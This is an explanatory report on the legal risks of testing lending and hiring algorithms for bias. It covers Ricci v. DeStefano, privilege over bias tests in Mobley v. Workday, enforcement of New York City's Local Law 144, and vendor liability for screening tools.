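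The study can't show how common any of these practices is. Its sample wasn't representative and included nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. Interviewees may have described their own programs favorably. The interviews took place before the recent federal changes, and the CFPB has since stopped examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. If lenders tested mainly because of supervision, some have probably cut back, but no follow-up study appears to have measured this.

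Employers never faced comparable inspections, because the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. After the agency closed a former Amazon delivery driver's case, the driver sued to reopen it. A judge dismissed the suit that November because the driver had no standing to challenge the agency's priorities, and noted that the driver could sue Amazon directly.

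### The legal risk of fixing a disparity

A firm that changes its decisions to reduce a disparity may face a disparate treatment claim from the people who lose out. The lawsuit over New Haven's firefighter exam shows how much evidence an employer needs to defend such a change. On the test for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. When the city threw out the results, white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued.

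In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court accepted that these figures, including a ratio of 0.54 for Black candidates, would have been enough for the first step of a disparate impact case. But the Court held, five to four, that the figures didn't give the city the "strong basis in evidence" it needed. The city would have lost such a case only if the exam wasn't job related or the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity, and it had no strong evidence of either.

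An employer therefore can't rely on an impact ratio alone to justify throwing out test results. It also needs evidence that the test is poorly related to the job or that a better alternative exists. A search for alternatives can supply evidence of the second if it finds an equally effective model with a smaller gap.

The harder question is what a firm may do before it scores anyone. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the view that even a race-neutral change is discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Callais*, in which a majority of the Supreme Court required strict scrutiny whenever race plays a role in a government decision. It also relies on weaker authority, including Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci* and a dissent by Justice Alito. Alito dissented when the Court declined to review an appeals court ruling that upheld a Virginia high school's admissions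 policy, which didn't use applicants' race.

The opposing view is that a firm may compare models by their effects and choose the fairer one, as long as it then applies the same model to everyone. New Haven's firefighters had studied for an exam and passed it before the city discarded the results, but no applicant has a result to lose before a model launches. Nobody is entitled to the version that one training run happened to produce. The third step of a Title VII case also presupposes such comparisons, since an employer could hardly adopt a less discriminatory alternative without knowing how both versions affect each group.

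This seems the better reading of the statute. The Office's answer rests on the Constitution, though, and a court that accepted it could limit what the statute allows. Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view that protected-class data must stay out of model development, but they leave the legal argument to other work. They learned in interviews that one firm's lawyers had approved a search that used group data only to compare models after training.

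For an employer, the risk depends on what it changes and when:

| Response to a gap | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Add points or lower the cut-off for one group | Title VII has expressly banned this since 1991 |
| Throw out results after scoring applicants | Disparate treatment if race is the reason, unless the employer has a strong basis in evidence |
| Use group data to train a fairer model | Disputed, and many lenders avoid it |
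| Choose among finished models by comparing their gaps | Better supported, but the Justice Department's reasoning would count it as discrimination |
| Remove an input that doesn't predict performance | Lowest risk, because the employer has a reason unrelated to race or sex |

Under Regulation B, someone could similarly claim that a lender chose its inputs to advantage one group. If the bank drops months at the current address, it should record whether that input improves its predictions of repayment within each group. If it doesn't, the bank has a reason for dropping it that would hold even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

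### Privilege and the written record

If the bank records a failing ratio of 0.74 and does nothing, an applicant's lawyer can use the result as evidence that the bank knew about the disparity. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. But not testing also carries legal risk, since Massachusetts held the lack of testing against the student lender Earnest.

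Many firms therefore try to keep their results confidential. The most detailed federal ruling on this comes from *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software. The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, three facts supported the claim of attorney-client privilege: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the testing was to give legal advice, and the company hadn't submitted the results to a regulator.

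The plaintiffs objected that code and test data are technical work, not conversations with a lawyer. The judge distinguished raw applicant data, which isn't privileged, from the lawyers' choices about which data to test and how, which can reveal their legal thinking. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the district judge upheld the ruling on June 24. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

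A firm may lose this protection if it relies on its bias testing as evidence. Workday didn't lose the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet, but it hadn't argued in court that the tests showed its tools were unbiased. If it does, it may have to hand over the data. A firm that wants credit for its testing, for example under California's rules for hiring tools, will probably have to disclose it.

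Routine tests are also hard to keep secret. A quarterly check by the bank's own analysts serves a business purpose, so the bank should assume an opponent could obtain the results. Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants, recommends keeping tests for legal advice separate from tests that a regulation requires. National Law Review describes a similar approach, in which lawyers direct the assessment and the firm later prepares a summary that isn't privileged. A lawyer needs to decide which kind of test it is before it starts.

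The self-test privilege in Regulation B applies only to tests that create information the bank couldn't get from its loan files or other credit records. Sending in invented applications would qualify, and so could a survey asking applicants about their race. Using BISG to compare approval rates by race generally wouldn't, because the bank calculates those rates from names, addresses and decisions it already has. The privilege protects the results of a self-test but not its method or the fact that it took place, and the bank loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defense.

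The bank needs its own record of who saw a failed result, what they decided and why, regardless of what stays confidential. Without one, its lawyers may be unable to explain years later why the bank kept using the model.

### How New York City's audits have worked

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias test but leaves the surrounding decisions to employers. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes software that the auditing company Eticas built to do the calculations, which are fairly simple. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

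Employers also decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to each résumé can say that the score is one factor among several. An outsider usually can't check that claim, because it depends on how the recruiters use the score.

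In the 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers may not use such tools, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, or may be breaking it. Bommasani and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". Wright and colleagues couldn't calculate a violation rate because they didn't know how many of the employers the law covered.

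The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

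The department had particular trouble when employers posted no audit and didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but these deter few employers if the city can't tell who is covered.

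The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and stricter enforcement may follow. An employer that considers itself exempt should have a lawyer record why, based on how recruiters actually use the score.

### Who answers for a vendor's tool

Employers often buy their screening software, and the vendor may argue that only the employer made the decision. That argument is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and later versions of his complaint added sex discrimination.

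In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency", but let the plaintiffs argue that it acted as an agent of the employers, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The court reasoned that a sharp distinction between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The ruling didn't decide whether any tool had discriminated.

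In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected all of them. The judge thought the court could decide for the whole group whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. The decision was preliminary, with a low standard of proof, and the order allowed Workday to challenge it once the parties had gathered more evidence.

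Two rulings in mid-2026 went mostly against Workday. On June 22, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. She also held that a vendor acting as an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, as Maatman and colleagues explain. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

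The dispute has since turned to whether the applicants can sue together. By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both filings, summarizes the company's arguments:

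- The case involves three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the great majority of the 15,000, no evidence shows that any of these features scored or screened them.
- Recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decided whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
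- Applicants reported rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and also from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The missing ages may be the most serious problem for the age claim, because without them nobody can compare selection rates for older and younger applicants. But missing data doesn't show that the tools are fair. In the May 2026 ruling on evidence, the court found that Workday had no legal right to demand its customers' applicant data, while some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday (Maatman and colleagues). The comparison between employers is also weak evidence. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a useful comparison would test whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that had a feature turned on.

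The judge has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the court would still not have decided whether the software discriminated, and the people who joined would have to pursue their cases individually, which few could afford.

Employers may still be liable even if the vendor is too. Mills notes that a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Before buying a screening tool, an employer should have a lawyer make sure the contract says who keeps the applicant data and who runs the tests. The employer should also log which features were on for each job and what score each recruiter saw, because neither side in the Workday case seems able to reconstruct this easily.

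### Dividing the work between the tool and people

For the checks on lending and hiring models, the work divides as follows.

| Test | What the tool establishes | What a person must decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating race or sex | Each applicant's probability of belonging to a group, and the error where self-reports exist | Whether the estimates are good enough, and whether to ask applicants instead | Statistician and lawyer |
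| Comparing selection rates | The size of the gap and whether chance could explain it | Which stages, jobs and groups to compare, and what caused the gap | Statistician and lawyer |
| Proxy screening | How strongly an input reveals a group | Why the firm uses the input, and whether that reason is sufficient | Model validator and lawyer |
| Matched applications | Whether the output changes with a name or other signal | What else the signal suggests, and whether the firm knew about the effect | Auditor and lawyer |
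| Correlating scores with job performance | How strong the relationship is among people the employer hired | Whether the measure reflects the job and is fair to each group | Industrial psychologist |
| Searching for alternatives | The accuracy and disparity of each model it tried | How much accuracy to give up, and whether the search method is lawful | Executive and lawyer |
| Checking adverse action reasons | Which factors lowered the score, compared with a chosen reference | Which reasons are the principal ones, and whether the wording is specific enough | Model validator and lawyer |
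| New York City audit | Impact ratios under the city's formula | Whether the law covers the tool, and whether the data reflect how the employer uses it | Employer's lawyer and independent auditor |
| Retesting after launch | How far results have moved since the last test | Whether to keep using the model while someone investigates | Executive, with advice from the validator and lawyer |
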